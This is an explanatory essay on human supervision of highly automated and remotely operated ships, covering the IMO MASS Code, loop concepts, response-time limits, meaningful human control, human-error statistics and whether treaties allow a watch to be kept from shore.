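# Human supervision of highly automated transport: the law, the safety evidence and the case of ships operated from shore

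## What does it mean to supervise a ship or vehicle that steers itself?

In human supervision of automated transport, a machine steers a ship, car, aircraft or train while a person watches, ready to step in. That person is needed less and less often, but the law often still requires one. At sea, the person may work from an office on land. Since 1 July 2026, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) has set out how such ships should work. It defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, "to a varying degree", operate independently of human interaction. Both a crewed ship with a single self-steering function and a ship with nobody aboard can qualify.

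### One voyage, seen from the ship and from the shore

In 2023 the Eidsvaag Pioner, a cargo ship that carries feed to fish farms off the Norwegian coast, undocked itself from the quay at Averøy. It steered itself out of the harbour to open sea and then between islands, keeping clear of other vessels. The round trip to an ocean fish farm took 13 hours and covered about 160 nautical miles (roughly 300 kilometres), according to gCaptain's *Fish Farm Support Vessel Completes Complex Autonomous Voyage in Norway*. People in Ålesund started, managed and monitored the voyage from a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. MarineLink reported that the ship ran autonomously for some stages of the trip and people operated it remotely for others. A crew stayed aboard throughout, for safety and because regulations required it.

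A shore control centre partly copies the ship's bridge. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the Norwegian centre that Massterly runs, where operators have alarms, camera feeds and plans of the ship's layout. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a newer design in which screens for watching several ships display only the most critical information while all is well. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew ashore gets an alert and the screens switch to the full picture that operators use for a single remotely operated vessel. SINTEF and its partners demonstrated this kind of fleet management in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. The electric cargo ship Marit, built to cross that fjord with nobody aboard, still carries two people who can take control while it awaits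 final approval.

Several institutions and treaties govern who must be aboard a ship and what they must do. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that sets global shipping rules. The flag State is the country where a ship is registered, and it certifies the ship and enforces the rules on it. The MASS Code calls the flag State's authority "the Administration". The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out states' rights and duties at sea, including a flag State's duties towards its ships. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for building, equipping and running ships. The collision regulations (COLREG) are the traffic rules of the sea, and they require every vessel to keep a lookout, which is a continuous watch by sight, hearing and other available means. The seafarer training convention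 (STCW) sets standards for training, certificates and watchkeeping.

The MASS Code supplements these treaties. IMO adopted it in May 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), ships that use it must still comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory rules, and a binding version should enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

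Suppose a cargo ship is crossing a fjord when a ferry appears to starboard on a collision course. Under COLREG the cargo ship must give way, which here means turning to starboard and passing behind the ferry. The navigation system calculates the turn.

With a human in the loop, the ship turns only after an officer has checked and approved the new course shown on the screen. With a human on the loop, the ship turns by itself while an officer watches on the screen and can stop the turn or steer differently. With the human out of the loop, the ship turns by itself and either nobody is watching or nobody could intervene before the ferry has passed.

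The difference matters when the officer is looking elsewhere. A ship that needs approval to turn holds its course towards the ferry, while one that can act without approval turns anyway. Turning helps if the system has classified the ferry correctly but is dangerous if it has mistaken the ferry for a moored barge. A person in the loop can block a wrong action but can also delay a right one, whereas a person on the loop adds safety only by noticing the error in time to intervene.

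People now use "human in the loop" loosely for any rule that requires a human supervisor. Strictly speaking, most such rules require only a human on the loop. The MASS Code has examples of both. Under the text that IMO adopted, a human is in the loop for voyage planning, because an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master, the one person responsible for the ship at that time, has approved it. The provisions on collision avoidance contain no such approval step. Under them, decisions should be timely and follow COLREG, and under a separate provision the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master is then on the loop, and the ship may turn to avoid a ferry without approval as long as the master can intervene.

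Shipping companies describe their systems in much the same terms, and both of the following examples put people on the loop. The Japanese shipping line NYK (2025) says its navigation system avoids collisions and groundings automatically "under crew supervision". The fertiliser company Yara says its container ship Yara Birkeland made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, travelling 11 nautical miles from factory to port under human supervision.

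That still leaves open how quickly the person could act. An officer at the screen and an officer asleep beside an alarm can both intervene in principle. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, separate the two cases with a pair of times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, gain an understanding of the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe unaided. An operator can safely leave the controls for a known period only if

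T_DL > T_MR

and if the system can work out its own deadline and sound the alert that far ahead. As rough values, the three researchers put T_MR near zero for someone giving continuous attention, above about one minute for someone awake but busy with another task, and above about 20 minutes for crew who must be woken and mustered.

If the cargo ship and the ferry are three nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, they will meet in nine minutes and have less time than that to make a useful turn. If the system raises an alarm at this point because it cannot resolve the encounter, an officer doing paperwork nearby has a fair chance of acting in time. The sleeping officer has no chance and is out of the loop for this manoeuvre, whatever the manning document calls the job.

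### Steering, watching and advising from a distance

Being ashore does not settle which of these positions a person holds, because people do several different jobs from shore.

In direct remote control, a person ashore steers the vessel. The Novandi 2, a cargo barge on the waterways of Wallonia in southern Belgium, works this way and has little autonomy, because a person decides each move. Its captains sit in control centres in Antwerp and Charleroi, with cameras giving them a view all round the vessel and sensors reporting on engine, navigation and surroundings, according to newmobility.news' *First remote-controlled cargo barge sets sail on Walloon waterways* (2026). Helmsmen and sailors remain aboard and can intervene by hand.

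In supervision, the ship steers itself while a person on the loop monitors it through a data link. In remote assistance, a term from road traffic, a person gives an automated vehicle advice or permission from a distance, such as permission to pass a stopped lorry, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. Japan has a similar arrangement at sea, in which a person chooses the route and the ship does the steering. Shore centres there monitor four commercial ships by satellite. The Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* shows a centre sending an updated route to a ship, which then changes course under way.

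A supervisor is supposed to look for trouble, while an assistant can wait for a call, which comes only if the automation has detected that something is wrong. If the system has misclassified a ferry as a moored barge, for example, that error will not trigger a call. Assistance alone therefore does nothing about the errors that the automation fails to detect, and those errors are a large part of the reason for having a person there.

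One operator may do all of these jobs in a single shift. In the design SINTEF describes, the crew ashore watches several ships until an alert, then concentrates on the one in difficulty. The MASS Code uses the title "remote operator" for any qualified person engaged to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre, so the title does not show whether that person is steering, watching or waiting for a call.

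### What the supervisor has to know

Each of these jobs depends on situational awareness. The IMO text defines this as having three levels: perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

In the ferry example, perception is seeing the echo on the radar or the lights on the camera feed. Comprehension is understanding that this is a ferry under way on the starboard side, so one's own ship must give way. Projection is working out that the two will meet in nine minutes, and that turning to starboard now will take the ship clear of the ferry but towards a shoal. Someone who glances at a screen full of correct data may perceive everything on it without understanding the situation or knowing what the ship is about to do.

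Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should also maintain "adequate situational awareness" by continuously analysing the current situation and predicting how it will develop. The software and the operator therefore each form a picture of the ship's surroundings, and the operator has to know where the two differ to catch a mistake. An officer steering by hand does not have this extra task. Even a sharp live video feed is not enough for supervision, because it can show a ferry without showing what the system has identified it as.

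### Where the system may work, and who can take over

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. These might include a particular stretch of water, a maximum wave height, a minimum visibility and all sensors running. For example, MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a design study for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. People would return to the controls near land or in traffic.

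The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship can operate safely, and it includes the design domains of all the separate systems. In the IMO text it also includes the division of tasks between people and machines, an addition that Rødseth and colleagues had argued for in 2021. The car industry, which coined the term operational design domain, left human responsibilities out of the concept because it was trying to build vehicles that need no human at all. Most people in shipping expected crew and automation to go on sharing control, so for them a description of weather, water and sensors left out the human part of the system. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* likewise says that the envelope extends the design domain with, among other things, the allocation of tasks between humans and automation.

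One of a ship's systems can leave its design domain while the ship stays within its envelope. If fog closes in and the cameras can no longer pick out small boats, the camera system has left its design domain. If radar and an attentive operator can make up for the loss, the ship is still within its envelope, and the Code calls this a degraded state. If they cannot, the ship has to enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position. Because the envelope includes people, a ship can also leave it while every sensor is working, for example when the plan assigns a task to an operator who is not available.

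To override a function is to take it over while it is running autonomously or remotely. Under the Code, the means of doing so should be simple, immediate and independent of the system they control, because a stop button that relies on the faulty software may not work. Sending a ship a new route is not an override, because the navigation system still carries it out. A person aboard can also override someone on shore, as when a sailor on the Novandi 2 takes the helm from the captain in Antwerp.

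### Why one label per ship misleads

It would be convenient to give every ship a single grade, and in 2018 IMO did so for a review of its own rules. It distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers aboard operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People at another location control the ship, with seafarers aboard.
3. People at another location control the ship, with no seafarers aboard.
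4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

No degree on the scale fits well for a ship that steers itself while someone ashore watches. PierNext, a publication of the Port of Barcelona, places the test vessels of SEAMLESS, the European research project behind the Oslofjord demonstration, mainly at the intermediate degrees because people supervise them from shore. But those degrees describe remote control, which is a different job from supervision.

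A more basic problem is that ships become autonomous one part at a time. SINTEF reports that three Norwegian ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and that one engineer oversees all three from a remote operations centre. Their navigators and captains are still on the ships, but the project hopes to move the navigators ashore later, and then the captains. On the 2018 scale, the bridge of such a ship would seem to be at degree one and the engine room closer to degree two. A ship's degree could also change from day to day. The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei can sail under its crew, under remote control from a shore station or autonomously, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026).

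Labels borrowed from cars also leave open who is aboard a ship and what that person is there for. The container ship Genbu has carried cargo between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026 with navigation "equivalent to Level 4", a reference to the car industry's scale of driving automation. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) explains the label as fully automated voyages without human intervention in designated waters. Yet a photograph in the foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member on the Genbu's bridge at night, monitoring the navigation screens. The label and the photograph need not conflict, because "Level 4" describes what the navigation system can do in certain waters.

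The IMO's MASS Code assigns a mode of operation to each function rather than a single grade to the whole ship. Navigation may be autonomous while people ashore operate the machinery, and the modes may change from one phase of the voyage to the next. Navigation itself is divided into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution, each of which may have its own mode. For every mode, the owner should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs them, who or what supervises them, and whether that supervisor is aboard or ashore.

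## Why require a human supervisor, and when does one make transport safer?

Lawmakers have several reasons to require a human supervisor, although an owner can name one for every function of a ship without making the ship safer. People can deal with situations the designers did not foresee, and they provide a second layer of protection when the machine fails. Someone also has to answer for what the ship does, and some duties at sea, such as rescue, call for human judgement. The last two reasons could hold even if the supervisor never prevented an accident.

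### Situations that nobody designed for

In March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructed a probable sequence of events before investigators had published their final report. In this account, the diesel generators were low on lubricating oil, and sensors registered low pressure as the oil sloshed about. An automatic safety function then shut the generators down to protect them, without input from anyone on the bridge or in the engine room. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engine crew restarted the generators roughly half an hour later.

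The designers had presumably reasoned that a stopped engine is better than a wrecked one, which is true almost everywhere except close to rocks in a storm. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. An operator ashore with a working data link could also have made that decision. But people aboard restarted the generators, and nobody in a remote operations centre could have gone down to the engine room.

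People do not always improvise well in such moments. *Skill And Knowledge Limitations In Marine Casualties* (McCallum, Forsythe and colleagues, 2000) examined accidents that US Coast Guard officers investigated in 1998 and 1999. In 60 of the serious ones, a person's action or inaction contributed directly. The researchers concluded that in 22 of those 60, the person had been unable to work out an adequate plan for the situation. This was the largest category, ahead of misapplied rules and slips of attention. Neither source shows how often people improvise well or badly.

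Like a remote assistant, an operator on shore who waits for an alarm depends on the automation to recognise trouble, which it is least likely to do in a situation its designers never imagined. Unforeseen situations are therefore a much stronger reason to require an operator who is already watching than one whom the system has to summon. Even so, Porathe notes that many studies have found that people are not good at monitoring automation that works well.

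### A second layer of protection

A supervisor who is less reliable than the machine can still make transport safer. Suppose a navigation system mishandles one dangerous encounter in 1,000, and a supervisor misses one in ten of its mistakes. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous encounter in 10,000 goes wrong. *Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, likewise says that removing a person from a system also removes part of its error checking.

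An operator ashore and the ship's navigation system may not fail independently. An officer on the bridge can look out of the window when the radar picture seems odd, but an operator ashore sees only what the ship's sensors pick up and the data link carries. The navigation system uses the same sensors, so salt on a camera lens can hide a small boat from both. Suppose that 40% of the system's dangerous mistakes come from shared faults like this, which the operator cannot detect, and that the operator catches 90% of the rest. The operator then catches only 54% of all the mistakes. Training could not raise that figure above 60%, but a separate camera that feeds only the operator's screen might.

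The display can also pass the automation's mistakes on to the operator. If the screen labels an approaching ferry "moored barge" and the operator trusts the label, human supervision fails along with the automation.

### Someone to answer, and someone to help

Shipping law places duties on people, especially the master, and a court cannot punish a navigation system. If nobody controls a ship, a court may have nobody it can fairly hold responsible for an accident. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

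This argument supports less than it first seems to. A shipowner can be liable for compensation even if nobody was watching the ship, because some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal connection. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that blaming someone who lacked these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Naming an operator on the watch list therefore does not ensure that anyone can fairly be held criminally responsible, and may only leave the blame with someone who had no chance of preventing the accident. The law needs an identifiable person with real power over what the ship does, and that could be the manager who decides whether it sails.

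Rescue raises a different problem, because a designer could hardly write rules in advance for all the decisions it involves. Under UNCLOS, flag States must require masters to help people in danger of being lost at sea, so far as they can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. If an uncrewed cargo ship had been nearby when the Viking Sky's captain sent out a distress call, someone would have had to decide whether to send the cargo ship towards a coast full of reefs in 15-metre waves. That person would also have had to judge what help a ship with nobody on deck could give, and how much danger to the ship was acceptable with no crew aboard.

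Such decisions are rare, however, and most begin with a call. They are a reason to have a master whom rescue services can reach at any hour, which is a lighter requirement than continuous watching. The exception is someone in the water who cannot call, because a person or a sensor has to spot them before there is any decision to make.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted people, rather than computers, to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and to remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one as design requirements, and applied it to automated driving as well as to weapons.

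The two philosophers started from a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. They treated an autonomous system as part of how people decide and act, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call one of these conditions tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. A system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason does not meet this condition. In one of their examples, an image classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have taken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A ship's navigation system could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to recognise moored barges by the quay behind them. It might do well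 in every test in open water and then treat a ferry passing in front of a quay as a fixed object.

The relevant reasons at sea include avoiding collisions, obeying COLREG and following customs that no rule expresses in numbers. COLREG requires ships to act "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship. Porathe notes that a close pass might be efficient for the automation but seem provocative to the officer on the other ship. On the road, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated vehicle to obey all public traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, but not one driver's own interpretation of them. A ship run from shore would likewise have to respond to more than its operator's wishes. The Viking Sky's shutdown function seems to fail the tracking condition, because the captain's good reasons for keeping the engines running could not affect it.

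The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The two philosophers describe how, in an army, different people may hold these kinds of understanding, and the same could happen in shipping. A supplier's engineers know that their cameras miss kayaks at dusk, but assume that the remote operator will look out for them. The remote operator accepts that responsibility but believes that the cameras can detect kayaks. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though the ship has engineers, an operator and a master.

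Part of the remedy is for users to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A remote operator starting a watch would find out which sensors are working, what those sensors tend to miss and how late an override can still succeed. Designers also have a duty to make such checks practical.

On this account, a supervisor can be present without having control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Control also does not require anyone to be close to the machine in space or time, so working from shore does not in itself rule it out. Changing the machine's surroundings can also help to keep it under control, and the philosophers suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely mix with cyclists. By the same reasoning, a small ferry in a channel closed to all other traffic might be under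 meaningful human control with nobody watching it.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee safety either. Suppose an owner sets a ship to maintain speed in fog because delays cost money. The ship is under meaningful human control, because its behaviour reflects its owner's reasons and can be traced to someone who knew the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results, since they regard control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient.

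They also leave open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, because they think both depend on the setting. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the framework and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply it more easily. The two conditions are a good way for a flag State to find gaps in a proposed arrangement, such as when everyone assumes someone else is watching for kayaks, but they do not set a threshold for approving it.

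### Does human error cause most accidents?

Advocates of autonomous ships often cite the estimate that 75 to 96% of marine accidents can be attributed to human error, which seems to be decisive evidence against human supervisors. The insurer Allianz repeats the estimate and cites its own 2012 report, prepared with Cardiff University. Canadian Underwriter (2012) carried the same range when the report came out. McCallum and colleagues credit the figure to a US Coast Guard team that worked on accident prevention in 1995. They also report that the same team found that the Coast Guard lacked the information to assess how far human factors contributed to accidents.

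The range appears to combine results from studies of different things, rather than show the margin of error around a single estimate. The textbook chapter *Human Error in Shipping* gives separate figures of 84 to 88% for tanker accidents, 79% for groundings of towing vessels and 89 to 96% for collisions. It also cites a Dutch study that found human error in 96 of 100 accidents.

Earlier figures also rested on weak evidence. The Maritime Transportation Research Board's *Human Error in Merchant Marine Safety* (1976) linked at least 80% of accidents to human error. Part of its evidence was that human-error accidents accounted for 85% of one insurance syndicate's payouts, which is a share of money rather than of accidents. Allianz's finding that human error lay behind 75% of the value of almost 15,000 liability claims has the same limitation. The 1976 report acknowledged that most accident records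 were by-products of legal proceedings, and that many contained no more detail than "human error" or "personnel fault".

McCallum and colleagues' own count was much lower. In 60 of 169 serious accidents (36%), a person's action or failure to act contributed directly and immediately. A sister study that used the same screening procedure found this in 49% of 200 cases. Both counts left out earlier mistakes in management, maintenance and equipment design, which the researchers thought made up the majority of human errors. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how far back an investigator looks. Because people design, build, load and schedule every ship, an investigator who looks back far enough will find a human mistake.

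Many of the people whose errors contribute to shipping accidents do not work on the ship. The U.S. Coast Guard (1995) traced about 80% of accidents to human and organisational causes. *Human error in marine accidents* (Sánchez Beaskoetxea Gómez, Basterrechea Iribar and colleagues, 2021) used US accident reports from 1975 to 2017 to separate the crew's errors from those of the company, pilots (the local experts who guide ships into port) and others. The University of the Basque Country's *Distinguishing human error in marine accidents* (2021) reports that crews were responsible for less than half of the human error. An uncrewed ship still has a company, a maintenance contractor and a designer, as well as programmers and remote operators, who can make new mistakes.

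Even a perfect count of crew errors would not show whether removing the crew makes a ship safer, because accident statistics omit the accidents that crews prevent. In an invented example, crews contribute to 80 of a fleet's 100 accidents a year and prevent 400 more that equipment failures and other ships' mistakes would have caused. Automation that made no mistakes of its own would remove the 80, but it would also have to prevent more than 320 of the 400 to make the fleet safer. The real numbers can't be found in accident reports, since a problem that the crew fixes is rarely reported. Porathe argues that removing people removes "human ingenious recovery" along with human error, and that the net result is not self-evident.

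Crews still make dangerous mistakes. Fourteen of the 60 human contributions that McCallum and colleagues classified were slips of attention or lapses of memory. Machines do not get distracted in the way people do, so automation may well prevent many accidents of that kind, but the statistic does not measure how many.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) raised a more serious objection after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the policies legitimize the use of faulty algorithms without fixing their flaws. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto the human overseer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's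 more mundane worry that overseers are "on a tight schedule" because they have many cases to review.

This could happen in shipping. Suppose a navigation system has trouble recognising small wooden boats. Without a supervisor, the flag State would probably refuse to approve it for coastal waters. With one, the owner can argue that the supervisor will notice the boats, and the flag State may approve the system. The requirement has then made the ship more dangerous, unless the supervisor does notice them.

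Green's evidence comes from government offices, and supervising a ship is easier in one way and harder in another. An official reviewing an algorithm's recommendation may never learn whether the decision was right, whereas a remote operator can often see within minutes whether the ship has passed clear of a hazard. That should make mistakes easier to recognise and learn from. But the official can usually leave a difficult file until the next day, while the operator cannot postpone a decision when a ferry is under way.

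Green would keep human oversight but make it subject to what Green calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A public vote on every navigation system would be excessive, but the demand for evidence would suit ships well, because the owner in the example would have to show that operators notice small wooden boats, and how often.

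Green also argues that an agency with a flawed algorithm should improve it or drop it, instead of relying on people to override it. The equivalent argument in transport is that it is better to test and correct the machine until it is safe enough than to pay someone to watch it.

### When supervision prevents more accidents than it causes

Whether that claim is right depends on how often the machine and the supervisor each go wrong. Supervisors can do harm as well as good. In the encounter with the ferry, the system may have planned a perfectly good turn to starboard. An operator who thinks that it has left the turn too late might steer to port instead and end up in the ferry's path. Supervision reduces the number of accidents only if

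f × d > i × e

where f is the rate of dangerous machine errors, d is the share of them that the human corrects, i is the rate of unneeded interventions and e is the chance that one of those interventions causes an accident.

This example uses invented numbers for 100,000 hours of operation, or a little over 11 years of continuous sailing. It assumes that every uncorrected dangerous error causes an accident. A fairly poor system makes 10 dangerous errors in that time, and the supervisor corrects 70% of them, preventing 7 accidents. The supervisor also intervenes unnecessarily 200 times, about once every three weeks. Each of these interventions has a 1% chance of causing an accident, so together they cause 2 on average. Supervision therefore reduces the total from 10 accidents to 5. A better system makes only 1 dangerous error. The same supervisor now prevents 0.7 accidents on average but still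 causes 2, which raises the total from 1 to 2.3.

| Dangerous errors (f) | Accidents prevented (f × d) | Accidents caused (i × e) | Total without supervisor | Total with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

With these values for the supervisor, the break-even point is about 2.9 dangerous errors per 100,000 hours, and adding a supervisor reduces accidents only if the system makes more errors than that. The table supports assuring the machine rather than relying on a supervisor. Adding a supervisor to the poor system cuts accidents from 10 to 5, while using the better system without a supervisor cuts them to 1.

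However, an owner has to know that the better system is that good. To be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 100,000 hours, the owner would need about 300,000 hours without one. That is 34 years of continuous sailing for one ship, and a major software update could make much of the record irrelevant. If the owner believes that the rate is 1 per 100,000 hours but admits that it might be 10, the same supervisor would lower the expected number of accidents as long as the chance that it is 10 is more than about one in five. The chance could easily be that high for a new system with a short record, and the case for supervising it would weaken as the record grew.

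An owner can also try to improve the supervisor's performance. With the better system, supervision prevents as many accidents as it causes if unneeded interventions fall from 200 to 70, or if the chance that each causes an accident falls from 1% to 0.35%. Telling operators to step in at the slightest doubt may make supervision less effective. If they then corrected 90% of the poor system's errors but intervened unnecessarily 500 times, they would prevent 9 accidents and cause 5, reducing the net gain from 5 accidents prevented to 4.

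The model treats all accidents as equal. If the machine's errors lead to collisions with ferries and the supervisor's lead to scraped paint, supervision may be worthwhile even for the better system. The model also treats the four quantities as independent, which they probably are not. An operator who has something to correct only once in 11 years may be out of practice by then, so d could fall as f falls. But an operator who reports near misses helps engineers lower f for the whole fleet, a benefit the model leaves out.

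It leaves out accountability and rescue. A lawmaker who accepted the second row of the table could still require a master ashore to decide whether the ship sails and to take distress calls, and could tell that master to leave routine steering to the ship's automated system.

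## Does the law of the sea allow a watch to be kept from shore?

A flag State that wants to move the watch ashore must reconcile this with treaties written on the assumption that ships have crews on board. UNCLOS and SOLAS give it considerable freedom to do so. COLREG probably allows it too, provided that a person is actually watching. The main obstacle is STCW, which requires the officer on watch to be physically present on the bridge or directly beside it.

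Lawyers read these treaties either literally or functionally. On the literal reading, words such as "crew", "on board" and "bridge" presuppose people on the ship, so a ship with nobody aboard breaks the rules until states amend them. On the functional reading, a ship complies if it meets the purpose of each rule, and cameras, microphones, radar and a qualified person ashore can do that. *From National Rules to Global Norms*, a study of China's rules for autonomous ships, describes the same choice between "dynamic treaty interpretation" and amendment.

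Each side can appeal to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Because purpose can settle the meaning of an unclear word but can't override a clear one, the functional reading works better for rules whose wording is unclear.

### A master, officers and perhaps no crew

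Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. A suitably qualified master and officers must be in charge of each ship, and the crew's qualifications and numbers must be appropriate for that kind of ship. If nobody is aboard, it is unclear whether anyone is in charge of the ship in this sense, or whether it has a crew.

The requirement for a master is the easier one to meet from shore, because a person can be in charge of something from an office and article 94 does not mention the bridge. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz argues that article 94 is concerned with whether the flag State's arrangement produces qualified and effective control. On this view, appointing a master ashore is not enough, because the master also needs the information, time, authority and means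 to act. Leite Neves da Luz calls the lack of these a "capability gap".

The number of crew required aboard is more contentious. Regulation 14 of SOLAS chapter V requires governments to ensure that ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned", and the flag State decides what that means for each ship. Carey (2017), in *All Hands off Deck?*, points out that neither treaty sets a minimum, so an owner could propose a crew of zero. Carey finds some support in the English case *Hong Kong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki* (1962), in which a ship's engine-room staff were incompetent and too few. One judge remarked that the ship might have been seaworthy despite the shortage if the crew had been competent. Carey infers that competence matters more than headcount, and that with competent operators ashore the safe number aboard could in theory be zero.

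An empty engine room is very different from a short-handed one, because even a few competent engineers can reach the engines. In *Safely Navigating the Oceans with Unmanned Ships*, Stones sets out the objection that a crew of zero may not be "sufficient" if nobody can intervene directly, and may not be "efficient" if technicians have to travel to the ship for maintenance. Stones doubts that this would stop a flag State that wanted uncrewed ships, since the decision is its own, and expects such States to become popular places to register them. Not every country leaves the number open. Carey contrasts the United Kingdom, where an owner proposed a number for approval, with Singapore, whose regulations specified a minimum crew for each type of vessel.

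Other parts of SOLAS chapter V raise smaller problems. Ships at least 55 metres long must have an unobscured view of the sea from the bridge. A flag State may accept an unusual design if the visibility is as near as practical to what the regulation prescribes, and Stones suggests that cameras could qualify. Ships must also carry a compass that works without a power supply. Stones notes that such a compass is useless on an uncrewed ship, because without power the reading cannot reach anyone ashore.

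A flag State may exempt individual ships from parts of SOLAS chapter V after considering the voyage, its hazards and the safety of other ships. Such an exemption could suit a short crossing in quiet water, but Stones thinks granting exemptions ship by ship would become impractical as the fleet grew. The broader SOLAS exemption for ships with novel features does not cover chapter V.

### Rescue with nobody on deck

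Under article 98 of UNCLOS, masters who learn that someone is in distress at sea must go to help with all possible speed, so far as this may reasonably be expected of them. A master ashore can take the call and divert the ship, but when it arrives there may be nobody aboard to lower a net or pull an exhausted swimmer over the side.

The words "reasonably be expected" in article 98 might excuse an uncrewed ship that can only stand by, relay messages and shelter a lifeboat from the waves. But an owner could then reduce the duty by building a ship that can do no more. Leite Neves da Luz argues that a formal appointment cannot ensure compliance with the article if the design of the ship and the shore centre makes assistance impossible.

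IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* similarly provides that rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew, and that people who are picked up should have a safe place to stay and a way to talk to the remote operations centre. This would help someone strong enough to climb a ladder but do little for a person who is unconscious in the water.

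### A lookout by sight and hearing

Rule 5 of COLREG requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" in order to make a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision.

Read literally, Rule 5 requires a lookout by sight and hearing, which are human senses, "as well as" by other means. A ship that relied on radar alone would therefore break the rule. But the rule does not specify where the lookout must stand or require the lookout to see with the naked eye, so it could also be read functionally, to allow a person ashore to watch through cameras and listen through microphones.

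Hearing is the simpler case because SOLAS already accepts microphones. A ship with a totally enclosed bridge must have a sound reception system so that the officer inside can hear other ships' signals. Stones proposes sending the same sound to the remote control centre. If listening through a loudspeaker counts as hearing on an enclosed bridge, it seems that it should also count ashore, provided the sound arrives promptly and the operator can tell its direction.

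Whether an operator ashore can keep a lookout by sight depends largely on the camera. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart. A camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view is roughly as sharp, with 64 pixels per degree. It would show a four-metre kayak, side-on and one nautical mile away, about eight pixels wide. A camera with 1,920 pixels across 90 degrees would show the same kayak less than three pixels wide, and compressing the video for a satellite link might erase it. An operator could plausibly claim to keep a lookout by sight in daylight with the first camera, but not with the second. Under the functional reading, the flag State therefore has to test the camera system, and the result may differ at night or in rain.

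The picture also has to be recent. Stones warns that a continuous flow of information is of limited use if it does not reflect the ship's situation in real time. At 20 knots a ship covers about 10 metres a second, so with a two-second delay it is about 20 metres ahead of where it appears to be. This hardly matters in open sea, but a ship moving beside a quay at a quarter of that speed could hit something that still looks five metres away.

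All of this supports a lookout kept by a person ashore, but it does not show that software alone can keep one. That would require a further argument that a program classifying pixels is keeping watch "by sight". The duty applies at all times, so if the data link fails while nobody is aboard, the ship is in breach unless the software counts as the lookout. Rule 1 of COLREG lets governments adapt the requirements on lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment for vessels of special construction or purpose, but not the lookout requirement.

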